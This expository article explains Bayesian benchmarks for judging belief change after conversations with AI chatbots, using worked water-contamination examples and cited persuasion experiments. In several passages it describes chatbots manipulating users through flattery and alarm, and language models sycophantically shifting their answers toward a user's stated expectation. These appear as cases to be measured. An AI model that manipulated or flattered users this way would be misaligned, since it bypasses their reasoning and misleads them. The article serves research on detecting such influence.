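# Bayesian benchmarks for judging how AI conversations change beliefs

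## Belief change, manipulation and Bayes' rule

A Bayesian benchmark for belief change is a standard for judging how far a person should have changed their mind. A researcher takes the person's initial belief and the strength of the evidence they then met, and uses Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, to calculate what the belief should have become. Such a standard would be useful in research on AI persuasion. Experimenters can measure quite precisely how much people's views shift after a conversation with a chatbot, but the size of a shift does not show whether it was good or bad.

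### The before-and-after experiment

In most of these experiments, participants rate a belief, talk with an AI system and rate the belief again, while a control group does something else instead of having the persuasive conversation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, used this design to study belief in conspiracy theories. Participants wrote down a theory they found credible and their reasons for it. A language model condensed this into a single statement, and participants rated their confidence in the statement from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). They then exchanged several messages with a chatbot that argued against the theory, and rated the statement again. In the second of the two experiments, control participants chatted about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 in the main group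 and by 1.4 points among the controls.

The control group matters because ratings can move without any persuasion. Costello and colleagues kept only people whose first rating was 50 or higher. Some will have picked a higher number than they would on another day, and their second rating would fall whatever happened in between, an effect called regression to the mean. Orchinik and Rand (2026) had a similar problem in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Their AI argued against whichever side a participant started on, unless the participant began near the middle, so drift toward the middle would look like successful persuasion. They warn that their raw before-and-after scores are not clean causal estimates, and they base their conclusions on comparisons between randomly assigned groups.

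The choice of control also determines what effect a study measures. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, had control participants talk to the chatbot about travel, which separates the effect of discussing a policy from the effect of chatting with an AI. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave control participants information cards that favored one answer, as the AI did. Their comparison therefore measures what a conversation adds to slanted written information. Participants in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reported their beliefs repeatedly, so their beliefs can be traced over time, whereas the usual design measures them only twice.

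Suppose two residents of a town each think there is a 30% chance that the tap water contains more lead than the law allows. Each talks with a chatbot and comes away at 70%. The first resident saw sound measurements from taps around the town. The second saw no measurements, but the chatbot praised her for being more alert than her neighbors and described at length what lead does to a small child. An experimenter who has only the ratings would record the same 40-point increase for both. A good control group could establish that the conversations caused the increases, and how large the effects were, but not that only the first resident was given evidence. Finding out whether the water really is over the limit wouldn't distinguish the two cases either. If it is, the second resident has ended up closer to the truth by luck.

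Researchers in the field know about this problem. Hewitt and colleagues call it a central challenge to tell beneficial influence from harmful, and note that a user who changes their view on learning the details of a complex policy may have gained from the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues chose the name "persuasive efficacy" for their measure of changed beliefs and behavior, because the change may come from honest persuasion, from manipulation or from both. There is also some evidence that manipulativeness and the size of a shift are separate quantities. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), four automated methods for detecting manipulation or grading persuasion all failed to predict reliably how far people's beliefs moved across 1,035 conversations. (Poor detectors would produce the same result, so this is suggestive at best.)

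An experimenter can get closer by changing what the AI may use. When Costello and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade without evidence or argument, belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. Facts and arguments therefore seem to have caused most of the drop. But comparing the two groups cannot show whether those facts justified a drop of 11 points, or 3, or 40.

### Influence that bypasses reasoning

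A common explanation of what went wrong for the second resident is that the chatbot got around her reasoning. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, describe manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's rational capabilities, at least in paradigmatic cases. Akbulut and colleagues define it as deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the person's own scrutiny.

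The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives two reasons why it is appealing to think that manipulation works without engaging the target's reason. First, manipulation seems to be the opposite of rational persuasion. Second, the clearest imaginary cases, such as a subliminal advertisement that really could make people buy a drink, involve no deliberation.

Few real conversations are like that. The second resident was awake, could read every word, and may well have thought hard about it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) adopts the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between influence that operates outside awareness and influence that stirs emotions or desires the person is aware of, even against their reasoned judgment. Flattery and alarm are usually the second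 kind. A definition that covers both is more useful for studying chatbots, so bypassing reasoning here means changing a belief other than through the person's assessment of reasons and evidence.

Philosophers dispute whether influence is manipulative because it bypasses a person's rationality. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects that peer pressure and charm can manipulate people without bypassing their rationality, and that taking a credible witness's word skips conscious deliberation but is unlikely to be manipulation. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that a manipulator can use only good arguments. In Gorin's example, a man who hopes to inherit uses such arguments to talk his cousin out of believing in God, knowing that the cousin thinks a life without God is not worth living.

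Gorin's case shows a limit of any test for bypassed reasoning, because the cousin may revise his belief by exactly as much as the arguments justify, and the test would then detect no problem. Such a test can detect at most one common kind of bad influence, and assessing motives or harm requires other methods.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, because one conversation often contains both. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. A yes-or-no label fits such a case badly. It seems more promising to ask how much of the client's change of mind the health evidence can account for, which requires some way of determining how much a given piece of evidence should change a person's mind.

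### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

Bayesians treat belief as a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a person who is 80% confident in a claim as having a degree of belief, or credence, of 0.8 in it. A person's prior is the probability they give a claim before a conversation, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Both residents had a prior of 30% and a posterior of 70%.

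Suppose that measurements like the ones the first resident saw turn up in 49% of towns whose water is over the legal limit and in 9% of towns whose water is not, since old pipes in a few houses can also produce high readings. On her prior, 300 of every 1,000 towns are over the limit and 700 are not. The measurements turn up in 147 of the 300 and in 63 of the 700, so she now knows that her town is one of these 210. Of the 210, 147 are over the limit, which is exactly 70%, so her new belief is the one that the measurements support.

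Philosophers call this procedure conditionalization. The person drops every possibility that the evidence rules out and scales up the rest until they sum to one, keeping their proportions to each other. The calculation is shorter in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, or p/(1 − p). Bayes' rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

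The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 49/9, or about 5.4. The resident starts at odds of 3/7, multiplies them by 49/9 and gets odds of 7/3, which is again a probability of 70%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

posterior log odds = prior log odds + log likelihood ratio

The LessWrong page *odds technical explanation* uses base-2 logarithms, whose unit is the bit, so one bit of evidence doubles the odds. In bits, the resident goes from −1.22 to +1.22, so her evidence amounts to 2.44 bits. Another base would change only the unit. The scale is useful because independent pieces of evidence add up. A second, independent set of measurements of the same strength would add another 2.44 bits and take her to about 93%. A second report that only repeats the first set should add nothing.

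Log odds also correct a distortion in the usual way of reporting persuasion, as points moved on a rating scale. Under Bayes' rule, the same measurements should take someone who starts at 90% to 98%, and someone who starts at 5% to about 22%. Those are shifts of 8 and 17 points, against 40 for the resident who started at 30%, so she looks five times as suggestible as the person who started at 90%. In log odds all three have moved by the same amount, as they should, because they saw the same evidence.

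Bayes' rule gives much less guidance on which prior a person should start with. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, meaning roughly that the person's probabilities fit together. Objective Bayesians require more, for instance that people spread their credence evenly over certain possibilities unless they have a reason not to. A benchmark that starts from whatever prior a person has avoids this dispute, but it judges only how the person's beliefs change, so someone who started with a groundless conviction can pass it perfectly.

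### Why many treat the rule as a norm

Bayes' rule is a theorem about how probabilities relate to each other. The claim that people ought to conditionalize, or update their beliefs by this rule, is separate, and philosophers defend it mainly on grounds of coherence and accuracy. The coherence argument starts from bets. Someone who is 75% confident of a claim and 30% confident of its negation should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that pays $100 if it is false. They would then spend $105 to receive $100 whatever happens. Lewis and Teller extended this reasoning to changes of belief over time. A person who plans to update in some other way can be open to a series of bets, some before the evidence arrives and some after, that together guarantee a loss. Critics answer that a person may reasonably dislike betting, and that losing money is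 a practical fault, while the norm needs an epistemic justification. The accuracy argument avoids both objections by judging a credence by how close it is to the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. On standard measures of closeness, a person who decides in advance how to respond to evidence can expect, given their prior, to be most accurate by conditionalizing. Briggs and Pettigrew have since developed another accuracy-based argument for the same norm.

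People do not necessarily follow Bayes' rule. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) studies how users revise their expectations of an AI system, with Bayes' rule as the normative benchmark. Participants carried beliefs over from one task to the next where a rational agent would have started afresh. This happened without manipulation, so a gap between a person's posterior and the Bayesian one is weak evidence of manipulation by itself.

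Still, Bayes' rule distinguishes between the two residents. Praise for the second resident's alertness is about equally likely whether or not the water is safe. So is a vivid account of lead poisoning, unless the chatbot tends to raise the alarm only when there is cause. Without that tendency, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and Bayes' rule leaves her near 30%, about 40 points below where she ended. The proposal is to use each person's own prior and the likelihood ratio of what the AI presented to calculate the posterior that Bayes' rule gives, and to treat systematic departures from it as a possible sign that the influence bypassed people's reasoning.

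## The warranted posterior and the distance from it

Suppose the chatbot tells two more residents of the town, Ana and Ben, that a quick survey of local taps came out positive. Such surveys come out positive in 80% of towns whose water is over the lead limit and in 20% of towns whose water is within it, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4. Ana and Ben both had a prior of 30% that the town's water is over the limit, or odds of 3/7. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 12/7, a probability of about 63%. This is their warranted posterior under Bayes' rule. After the conversation Ana reports 80% and Ben reports 40%, so Ana has over-updated and Ben has under-updated.

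One number is enough for the prior, even if the person is unsure of it. Suppose Ana cannot decide between 20% and 40% and says 30% as a compromise. Bayes' rule takes 20% to 50% and 40% to 73%, and the midpoint of those is slightly under 62%. But a positive survey is also more likely if 40% was the better starting figure, so she should now lean toward it, and that brings her average back to 63%. Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, explain that the two effects always cancel exactly. (The people in their experiment did not behave this way, and moved less when they were surer of their prior.)

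### The updating ratio

In base-2 log odds, a likelihood ratio of 4 is worth 2 bits. Ana went from −1.22 to +2, a change of 3.22 bits, and Ben went from −1.22 to −0.58, a change of 0.64. The updating ratio divides the change a person made by the change the evidence warranted:

updating ratio = (posterior log odds − prior log odds) / log likelihood ratio

Ana's ratio is about 1.6 and Ben's is about 0.3. Ana moved as if the survey had a likelihood ratio of 9.3, and Ben as if it had one of 1.56. A person whose ratio is 0 did not move at all, and a person whose ratio is negative moved away from the conclusion the evidence supports. In the experiment by Chan and colleagues, people updated in the wrong direction in about 27% of the observations.

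The ratio has a serious weakness for research on manipulation because it becomes misleading or undefined when the evidence is weak or uninformative. With a likelihood ratio of 1.05, someone who drifts from 30% to 33% gets an updating ratio of almost 3, though they have hardly moved. With a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, the warranted change is zero and the ratio is undefined. This happens with the resident whom the chatbot won over with flattery and alarm, the case a researcher would most like to catch. The excess, which is the actual change minus the warranted change, is still defined. She moved 2.44 bits when the warranted change was 0, so her excess was 2.44 bits. It therefore seems sensible to report the excess alongside the ratio.

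### Percentage points or log odds

The excess can also be measured in percentage points, which are easier to read. Chan and colleagues use two such measures. The first is the number of points by which a person overshoots the Bayesian posterior, negative if they fall short. The second divides that number by the size of the Bayesian shift, because an overshoot of ten points is a large error when the evidence warranted a shift of five and a modest one when it warranted forty. With a warranted shift of 33 points, Ana overshot by 17, which gives 0.51, and Ben fell short by 23, which gives −0.70.

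Near 0 and 1, percentage points understate an excess, just as they understate a shift. Suppose a third resident, Carla, was already 95% sure that the water was over the limit. The same survey warrants a rise to 98.7%, but she reports 99.9%.

| | Prior | Warranted posterior | Reported posterior | Excess in points | Excess in bits | Updating ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 63.2% | 80% | +16.8 | +1.2 | 1.6 |
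| Ben | 30% | 63.2% | 40% | −23.2 | −1.4 | 0.3 |
| Carla | 95% | 98.7% | 99.9% | +1.2 | +3.7 | 2.9 |

Carla's belief is only about 1.2 percentage points above the warranted posterior, but this difference understates her error. On the evidence, she should expect to be wrong about once in 77 such cases, and she now expects to be wrong once in 1,000. She treated the survey as if its likelihood ratio were 53. Dividing her overshoot by the warranted shift also understates the error, because the result is only about a third, which is smaller than Ana's.

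Log odds have the opposite fault of being very sensitive at the ends of the scale. On a slider marked in whole percentages, moving from 98 to 99 is a change of about one bit, while moving from 50 to 51 is about a seventeenth of a bit. A rating of 100 has no finite log odds, so the researcher must drop it or replace it with something like 99.5, and the choice can affect the result. If Carla had pushed the slider nearly to the end just to express strong agreement, her score would be far less trustworthy than Ana's.

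### Grether's regression

Ana may have reached 80%, and an updating ratio of 1.6, by giving the evidence too much weight or by giving it the right weight but ignoring her prior. Someone who went only by the survey would in effect start from even odds, multiply by 4 and arrive at exactly 80%.

Economists separate these possibilities with a regression that goes back to Grether's *Bayes rule as a descriptive model* (1980), which tested the claim of psychologists that people ignore prior information when they revise their beliefs. It gives each of the two ingredients of Bayes' rule its own weight:

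posterior log odds = α × log likelihood ratio + β × prior log odds

Bayes' rule is the case in which the weight on the evidence, α, and the weight on the prior, β, are both 1. People underweight the evidence if α is below 1 and overweight it if α is above 1. Likewise, they underweight their prior if β is below 1, which is known as base-rate neglect, and overweight it if β is above 1. α can even be negative, which *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) describes as inference against the signal. The same paper estimates that its participants, on average, underweighted their priors (β = 0.68) and overweighted the evidence (α = 2.2).

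To estimate the two weights, a researcher needs many answers from people with different priors. Give the same survey to residents who start at 70%, and the warranted posterior is 90%. Someone who overweights evidence as much as Ana might have done would say 96%. Someone who ignores the prior would still say 80%, and would now look like an under-updater, with an updating ratio of about 0.4. The relation between the measures is:

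updating ratio = α + (β − 1) × prior log odds / log likelihood ratio

If people use their priors correctly, β is 1 and the updating ratio equals α. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) models updating this way, with a single weight on the evidence. Its participants began at 50%, where the prior log odds are zero and β has no effect on the answer. Studies of chatbot persuasion can rarely ignore β, because they recruit people who already hold a view.

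Regression coefficients are averages, so α can be near 1 even when almost no one weights the evidence correctly. Augenblick and colleagues, for example, found weights above 1 for weak evidence and below 1 for strong evidence, which could average out to about 1. Errors in the reported priors also bias β, usually toward zero. Chan and colleagues could correct for this because they had set the true prior themselves. They used it as an instrument, a second variable that predicts people's priors without sharing their reporting errors.

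Running a similar regression on raw probabilities can show a bias that isn't there. Ana's warranted posterior is 63% if she starts at 30% and 90% if she starts at 70%. The second prior is more than double the first, but the posterior is less than half again as high. This is because positive surveys are more common overall when more towns have bad water, so each one raises the probability by a smaller factor. An analyst who leaves out how common positive results are would conclude that a perfect Bayesian was neglecting her prior. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) proves that this omission biases the estimated weight on the prior, sometimes without limit. Odds avoid the problem because the overall frequency of the evidence appears in both the top and bottom of the ratio and cancels. This advantage probably outweighs the problems with log odds at the ends of the scale, at least where few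 people answer 0 or 100.

### Whose likelihoods?

All of these measures assume that the likelihood ratio is known. In the laboratory, the experimenter knows it because they built the process that generated the evidence. Chan and colleagues showed students a grid of black and white squares, told them that the computer had picked one square at random, and gave them the result of a color test that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The 80% test has a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as the survey. Augenblick and colleagues drew a card from one of two decks and told participants how many cards of each suit were in each deck. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that an experiment must give participants enough information to identify, in principle, the answer that the researcher will judge them by.

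A second standard uses the person's own stated likelihoods. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily with users. They ask a model how probable an outcome is, how probable a piece of evidence would be with and without that outcome, and how probable the outcome is given the evidence. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate a posterior from the first three answers and compare it with the fourth. They describe this as a test of coherence. It needs no correct answer, so it also works for moral judgments.

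*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* does something similar with people. Participants estimated how often an AI answered correctly, and also predicted what their estimate would be if its next answer were right or wrong. Someone who says 60%, and predicts 64% after a right answer and 54% after a wrong one, behaves as if they had already seen nine answers. The study used these predictions to calculate how far each later answer should move the person's estimate. Unlike in Ana's case, confidence in the prior matters here, because the belief is about a rate, not about whether a single claim is true.

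Nobody knows the true process behind most of what a chatbot says, so outside judges have to estimate the likelihoods, and the result depends heavily on their estimates. If one judge gives the survey a likelihood ratio of 2 and another gives it 8, Ana's updating ratio is 3.2 under the first estimate and 1.07 under the second.

The standards can disagree about the same person. Suppose Dev, who also starts at 30%, believes the chatbot when it tells him that the survey comes out positive in only 5% of towns with safe water. The true figure is 20%. His own likelihoods are 80% and 5%, a ratio of 16, which warrants the 87% posterior he reports. His updating ratio is therefore 1 by his own likelihoods, but 2 by the true process. Judges who know the survey's record would fail him, while judges who have only the transcript might accept the 5% and pass him.

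Dev reasoned soundly from false information, so it would be misleading to say his reasoning was bypassed. This is a reason to use a person's own likelihoods. But a chatbot that frightens someone may also make them overrate the evidence when the researcher asks about it, and then their stated likelihoods will justify whatever they now believe. Using both standards gives more information than using either alone. If someone is far from the outside benchmark but close to their own, they have probably misjudged the strength of the evidence. If they are far from both, they probably either went wrong in updating their belief on the evidence or answered carelessly.

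### Warranted beliefs can be false

None of these standards depends on whether the water is actually over the limit. Among the same 1,000 towns, the survey comes out positive in 240 of the 300 with too much lead and in 140 of the 700 without. The warranted posterior of 63% is further from the truth than Ben's 40% in those 140 towns, and further than Ana's 80% in the other 240. But a resident cannot tell from the survey which kind of town they live in, and 63% is the best single answer over all 380 towns. Its average squared distance from the truth (counting true as 1 and false as 0) is 0.233, against 0.261 for Ana's and 0.286 for Ben's.

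A person's belief can also match the benchmark for bad reasons. Atwell and colleagues gave language models the same evidence with and without a statement that the user expected a certain outcome. When the user's opinion raised a model's posterior, its distance from the benchmark generally grew if the posterior was already too high and usually shrank if it was too low. For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the typical error rose by about 10 percentage points in the first case and fell by about 10 in the second, so the average over all cases hardly changed. Similarly, if a chatbot flatters a person who habitually under-updates into moving further, their updating ratio might be 1, and the benchmark would not detect the flattery.

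### Scoring decisions instead of beliefs

Research on AI advice has a similar problem because it often defines appropriate reliance by outcomes, as following an AI when it is right and ignoring it when it is wrong, which people cannot know at the time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with a rational agent. The agent sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how often each is right in such cases, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff.

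Suppose a technician sorts photographs of water tests into positive and negative, and disagrees with an AI about 100 of them. The AI is right on 90% of the 60 sharp photographs but only 30% of the 40 blurred ones, where the technician is right on the other 70%. Always following the AI gives 66 correct answers, and never following it gives 34. Guo and colleagues call the better score, 66, the rational baseline. A rational agent follows the AI only on sharp photographs and expects 82 correct answers, which is the rational benchmark. Combining the technician's judgment with the AI's can therefore add at most 16 correct answers to the baseline.

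Suppose the technician follows the AI 70 times, on 55 sharp photographs and 15 blurred ones, and can expect 72 correct answers. An agent who had to follow the AI 70 times, but chose the best 70 photographs for it, could expect 78. The technician's expected score is 10 answers below the benchmark, with 4 lost by following the AI too often and 6 by following it on the wrong photographs. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss, and divide each by the 16 available, which gives 0.25 and 0.375.

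The distinction changed the interpretation of existing experiments. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help, and the original paper suggested that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people over-relied on the AI, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. In another study, where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational agent would have gained little from their opinions.

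A score for decisions penalizes an error in belief only when it leads to a worse choice. If a water filter is worth buying whenever the chance of excess lead is above 50%, Ana buys one at 80%, just as she would have at 63%, so over-updating doesn't change her decision. If the filter is more expensive and the threshold is 70%, she wastes money on a filter she would not have bought at 63%. The method also needs a known correct answer for every case and a payoff for every choice. Even with those, Guo and colleagues could only put upper and lower bounds on the rational benchmark when each case was a different piece of text, because no case came up often enough to show how reliable the AI was on it. Conversations about politics or conspiracy theories seldom come with agreed payoffs, and many political questions have no known correct answer either.

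## Measuring what people believed before and after

Ana's updating ratio of 1.6 came from two numbers she reported, 30% before the conversation and 80% after it. The calculation treats both as probabilities, which makes sense only if she understood that she was being asked for a probability and answered honestly and fairly precisely. Any error in either number affects the ratio, so a researcher could mistake the effects of a badly worded question for a sign of manipulation.

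### Asking for a probability

Persuasion studies often ask people how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. People may choose a rating of 80 to show how strongly they feel or which side they are on, rather than to report a probability of 80%. Someone can give an 80 to "the town has neglected its water pipes" without thinking there is a 20% chance that it hasn't. A person who gives a claim a probability of 80% should give its negation 20%, and should accept a bet on the claim at matching odds. An agreement rating doesn't commit them to either, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine how far the rating should move. Costello and colleagues used a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", which is closer to a probability because it is at least about truth. But a 75 on that scale could still mean either three chances in four or just "probably".

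To measure a belief as a probability, a researcher needs a claim that is either true or false and whose terms mean the same thing before and after the conversation. "The town's water is unsafe" doesn't qualify, because a chatbot could raise someone's rating just by persuading them to count lower levels of contamination as unsafe. A better claim would be "next March's official test will find more lead in the town hall's tap water than the law allows". The test result will settle the claim, so the researcher can also reward accurate predictions. Many claims in persuasion studies, such as those about secret plots, will probably never be settled. A researcher could ask about a related prediction instead, but that would measure a different belief.

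Asking about one event is also simpler than asking about a rate. Someone who estimates what percentage of the town's taps are over the limit has some degree of belief in every percentage from 0 to 100, and might report the most likely one, the middle one or the average. The economist Healy, in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, recommends asking for the probability of a single random case. Here that would be the probability that a tap picked at random is over the limit, and a person's belief about that is a single number.

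### Paying for honest reports

Economists often pay people according to how accurate their reports turn out to be. One common method is the quadratic scoring rule. If r is the reported probability, and x is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false, then:

payment = prize × [1 − (x − r)²]

Suppose the person's real belief is p. With probability p they lose a fraction (1 − r)² of the prize, and with probability 1 − p they lose r². Their expected loss, as a fraction of the prize, is therefore:

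p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The person's report affects only the last term, which is zero when r equals p, so an honest report gives the highest expected payment. But misreporting by ten percentage points costs only 1% of the prize on average.

The quadratic rule also assumes that people care only about their average payment. A report of 50% earns three-quarters of the prize whatever happens, which may tempt someone who dislikes risk to move toward 50%. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, removed this temptation by using the score, 1 − (x − r)², as the probability of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who prefers a better chance of the prize to a worse one should then report honestly, however they feel about risk.

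Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, compared the two rules in a laboratory with 120 people. They told participants how many red and blue balls were in an urn and asked for the probability of drawing a red one. When the right answer was not 50%, risk-averse participants missed it by an average of 15 percentage points under the quadratic rule and 9 under the binarized rule. Even 9 points is a large error for a question whose answer was on the screen.

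Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that explaining the binarized rule can make reports worse. They showed students a red urn and a blue urn, told them the probability that the computer had picked the red one, and asked them to report that probability. Accurate answers gave a better chance of winning $8. For a student who knows that the probability is 80%, the options look like this:

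| Report | Chance of prize if urn is red | Chance of prize if urn is blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

All the students were told that honest reports would give them the best chance of winning. Some also saw their chances of winning for each color as they moved the slider, and 41.5% of their reports were wrong, compared with 21.7% among students who did not see these figures. The difference came from questions where the right answer was not 50%, and many of the extra errors lay between the right answer and 50%. The reason may be that, as the table shows, reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the overall chance of winning by only one point but raises the chance in the unlucky case from 36% to 51%. Another group learned about the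 figures only from feedback after each round, and their error rate rose from 21.7% at the start to 34.2% by the last two rounds.

The students also reported posteriors after seeing balls drawn from the urn, and the same bias appeared. When the warranted posterior was well away from 50%, 11.6% of reports from students who saw the figures were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% from students who did not. On a Bayesian benchmark, a pull toward 50% looks just like under-updating. Suppose someone correctly moves from 20% to 80%, a change of 4 bits, but reports 30% and 70%. The reported change is only 2.4 bits, so their updating ratio is 0.6 instead of 1.

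Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalyzed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the bias toward the center. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) compared methods on the internet, where most persuasion experiments take place. They found that the binarized rule took participants more time and effort than a plain question without payment, and produced larger errors.

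A plain question therefore seems a reasonable default for persuasion research, and it is the only one of the two methods that works for claims that will never be settled. Researchers who pay for accuracy could tell people that they will earn the most by answering honestly, and offer the details on request. Danz and colleagues did this with the 60 students who saw no figures, and only one asked for the details.

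### Errors in the answers

An answer of 0% or 100% causes trouble even if the question is good. Prior odds of zero stay at zero when multiplied by any likelihood ratio, so Bayes' rule implies that someone who gives a claim no chance should never change their mind. Most people who push a slider to the end probably mean something weaker. Suppose a person drops from 100% to 90% after seeing evidence that warrants a fall of 4 bits. If the researcher replaces the 100% with 99.5%, the person's updating ratio is 1.1, but if the researcher uses 99.9%, it is 1.7. It would be better to ask people who choose 0% or 100% a follow-up question, with options such as 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

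An answer of 50% is also ambiguous, because it can mean even odds or "I have no idea". Rounding 47% to 50% does little harm, but someone who leans toward 20% may say 50% because they have never tried to put their view into a number. If the conversation prompts them to do so and they then say 20%, the researcher will record a fall of 2 bits even though their view has not changed.

The first answer can affect the second. People may remember it and repeat it to seem consistent, or adjust too little from it, and either would make them look like under-updaters. They may also guess what the experimenter wants. Erkal and colleagues point to this risk in an earlier comparison of the two scoring rules, where every participant read about both rules before answering, which could have made the purpose of the experiment obvious. The purpose is also hard to miss in a persuasion experiment, where participants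 rate a claim, a chatbot argues against it, and they rate it again. Participants who want to help may report a change in belief that did not happen.

Researchers could hide the claim among unrelated ones, or ask some participants for their belief only after the conversation. Comparing these participants with those who answered twice would show how much the first question affects the second answer. Researchers can use the second method for only part of the sample, because they need a person's prior to calculate the warranted posterior.

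Ordinary imprecision in people's answers distorts the updating ratio most near the ends of the scale. For example, suppose two people see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 and follow Bayes' rule exactly, one moving from 50% to 80% and the other from 96% to 99%. If the first person misplaces each answer by up to three points, their updating ratio can be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.2. With errors no larger than that, the second person might report 93% and then 99%, which gives a ratio of 1.4, or 99% and then 96%, which gives −1.0, as if they had moved by the full warranted amount in the wrong direction.

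Imprecise answers are a concern for research on conspiracy beliefs, because it recruits people who start high on the scale. Researchers could estimate this imprecision by asking the question twice before the conversation, with other tasks in between. They could then check whether a ratio is further from 1 than imprecision alone would make it.

### How firmly a person holds a prior

Firmness made no difference to Ana's warranted posterior, but it matters for beliefs about rates, such as how often a chatbot is right. Suppose Eve and Farid both expect a chatbot to answer 60% of questions about water correctly, but Eve has tried it a few times while Farid has used it for months. If it gets the next question right, Eve should raise her estimate by more than Farid, which we couldn't tell from the 60% figure alone.

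A Beta distribution can represent the difference. It spreads a person's belief over all the possible rates between 0 and 1, giving each rate q a weight proportional to:

q^(a−1) × (1 − q)^(b−1)

The numbers a and b work like counts of the right and wrong answers the person has already seen. Their sum, S, is the strength of the prior, and a/S is its average, which is also the probability that the next answer will be right. Eve's belief might have a = 3 and b = 2, and Farid's a = 30 and b = 20. New answers are added to the counts, so after c right answers and f wrong ones:

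warranted estimate = (S × prior + c) / (S + c + f)

One right answer should take Eve from 60% to 67% and Farid only to about 61%. If both report 61%, Farid has updated correctly, while Eve has made about 15% of the warranted change.

Researchers therefore need to measure S as well as the prior. They can ask for a whole distribution, and Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller compared five ways of doing so in online surveys. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* instead inferred S from only two predictions by each participant, one for if the next answer was right and one for if it was wrong. Under the formula, the gap between these predictions is 1/(S + 1), so a gap of 10 points implies an S of 9 and a gap of 5 points implies an S of 19.

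This makes the method very sensitive to rounding, since a shift of a few points in one answer can double the estimated strength of the prior. Some answers give no usable estimate. A person who gives the same figure in both cases would need an infinitely strong prior, and a person who expects to trust the AI more after a mistake does not fit the model.

### Half the Bayesian rate

The study's 240 participants each worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, with ten trials per task, or 7,200 trials in all. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each trial, the participant chose whether to use the AI's answer, saw whether it was right, and reported how likely the AI was to be right next time. That last question is close to ideal for a benchmark because it concerns a single event whose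 outcome is known almost immediately.

The researchers compared each change in belief, in percentage points, with the change that the Beta formula warranted. The slope between the two was 0.52, where 1 would match Bayes' rule, so people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as warranted. This agrees with many earlier experiments in which people under-update. The estimate used only participants whose hypothetical predictions passed strict checks, which left 3,430 of the 7,200 trials. With looser checks, the slope was 0.47.

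Beliefs carried over only partly between tasks. Someone who ended a task 10 points higher than another person started the next one about 3 points higher. Whether this is irrational is debatable, because an AI's record on grammar could be some evidence of its general quality. The pattern may also reflect lasting differences between optimists and skeptics. When the researchers compared participants only with themselves, the carryover shrank to 0.4 points and was no longer statistically significant, though this is a weak check with only two changes of task per person. Either way, people have different priors, so a researcher should measure each person's prior rather than assume a common one.

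### Reports that do not move

A slope of one half could mean that everyone moves half as far as they should, or that some reports move fully and others stay still. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed data from their earlier study to find out which, in *The Belief Update Gate*. Participants did not change their reports in 67.3% of trials. Across the trials that could be compared with the benchmark, the slope was 0.49, but it was 0.95 among the reports that changed.

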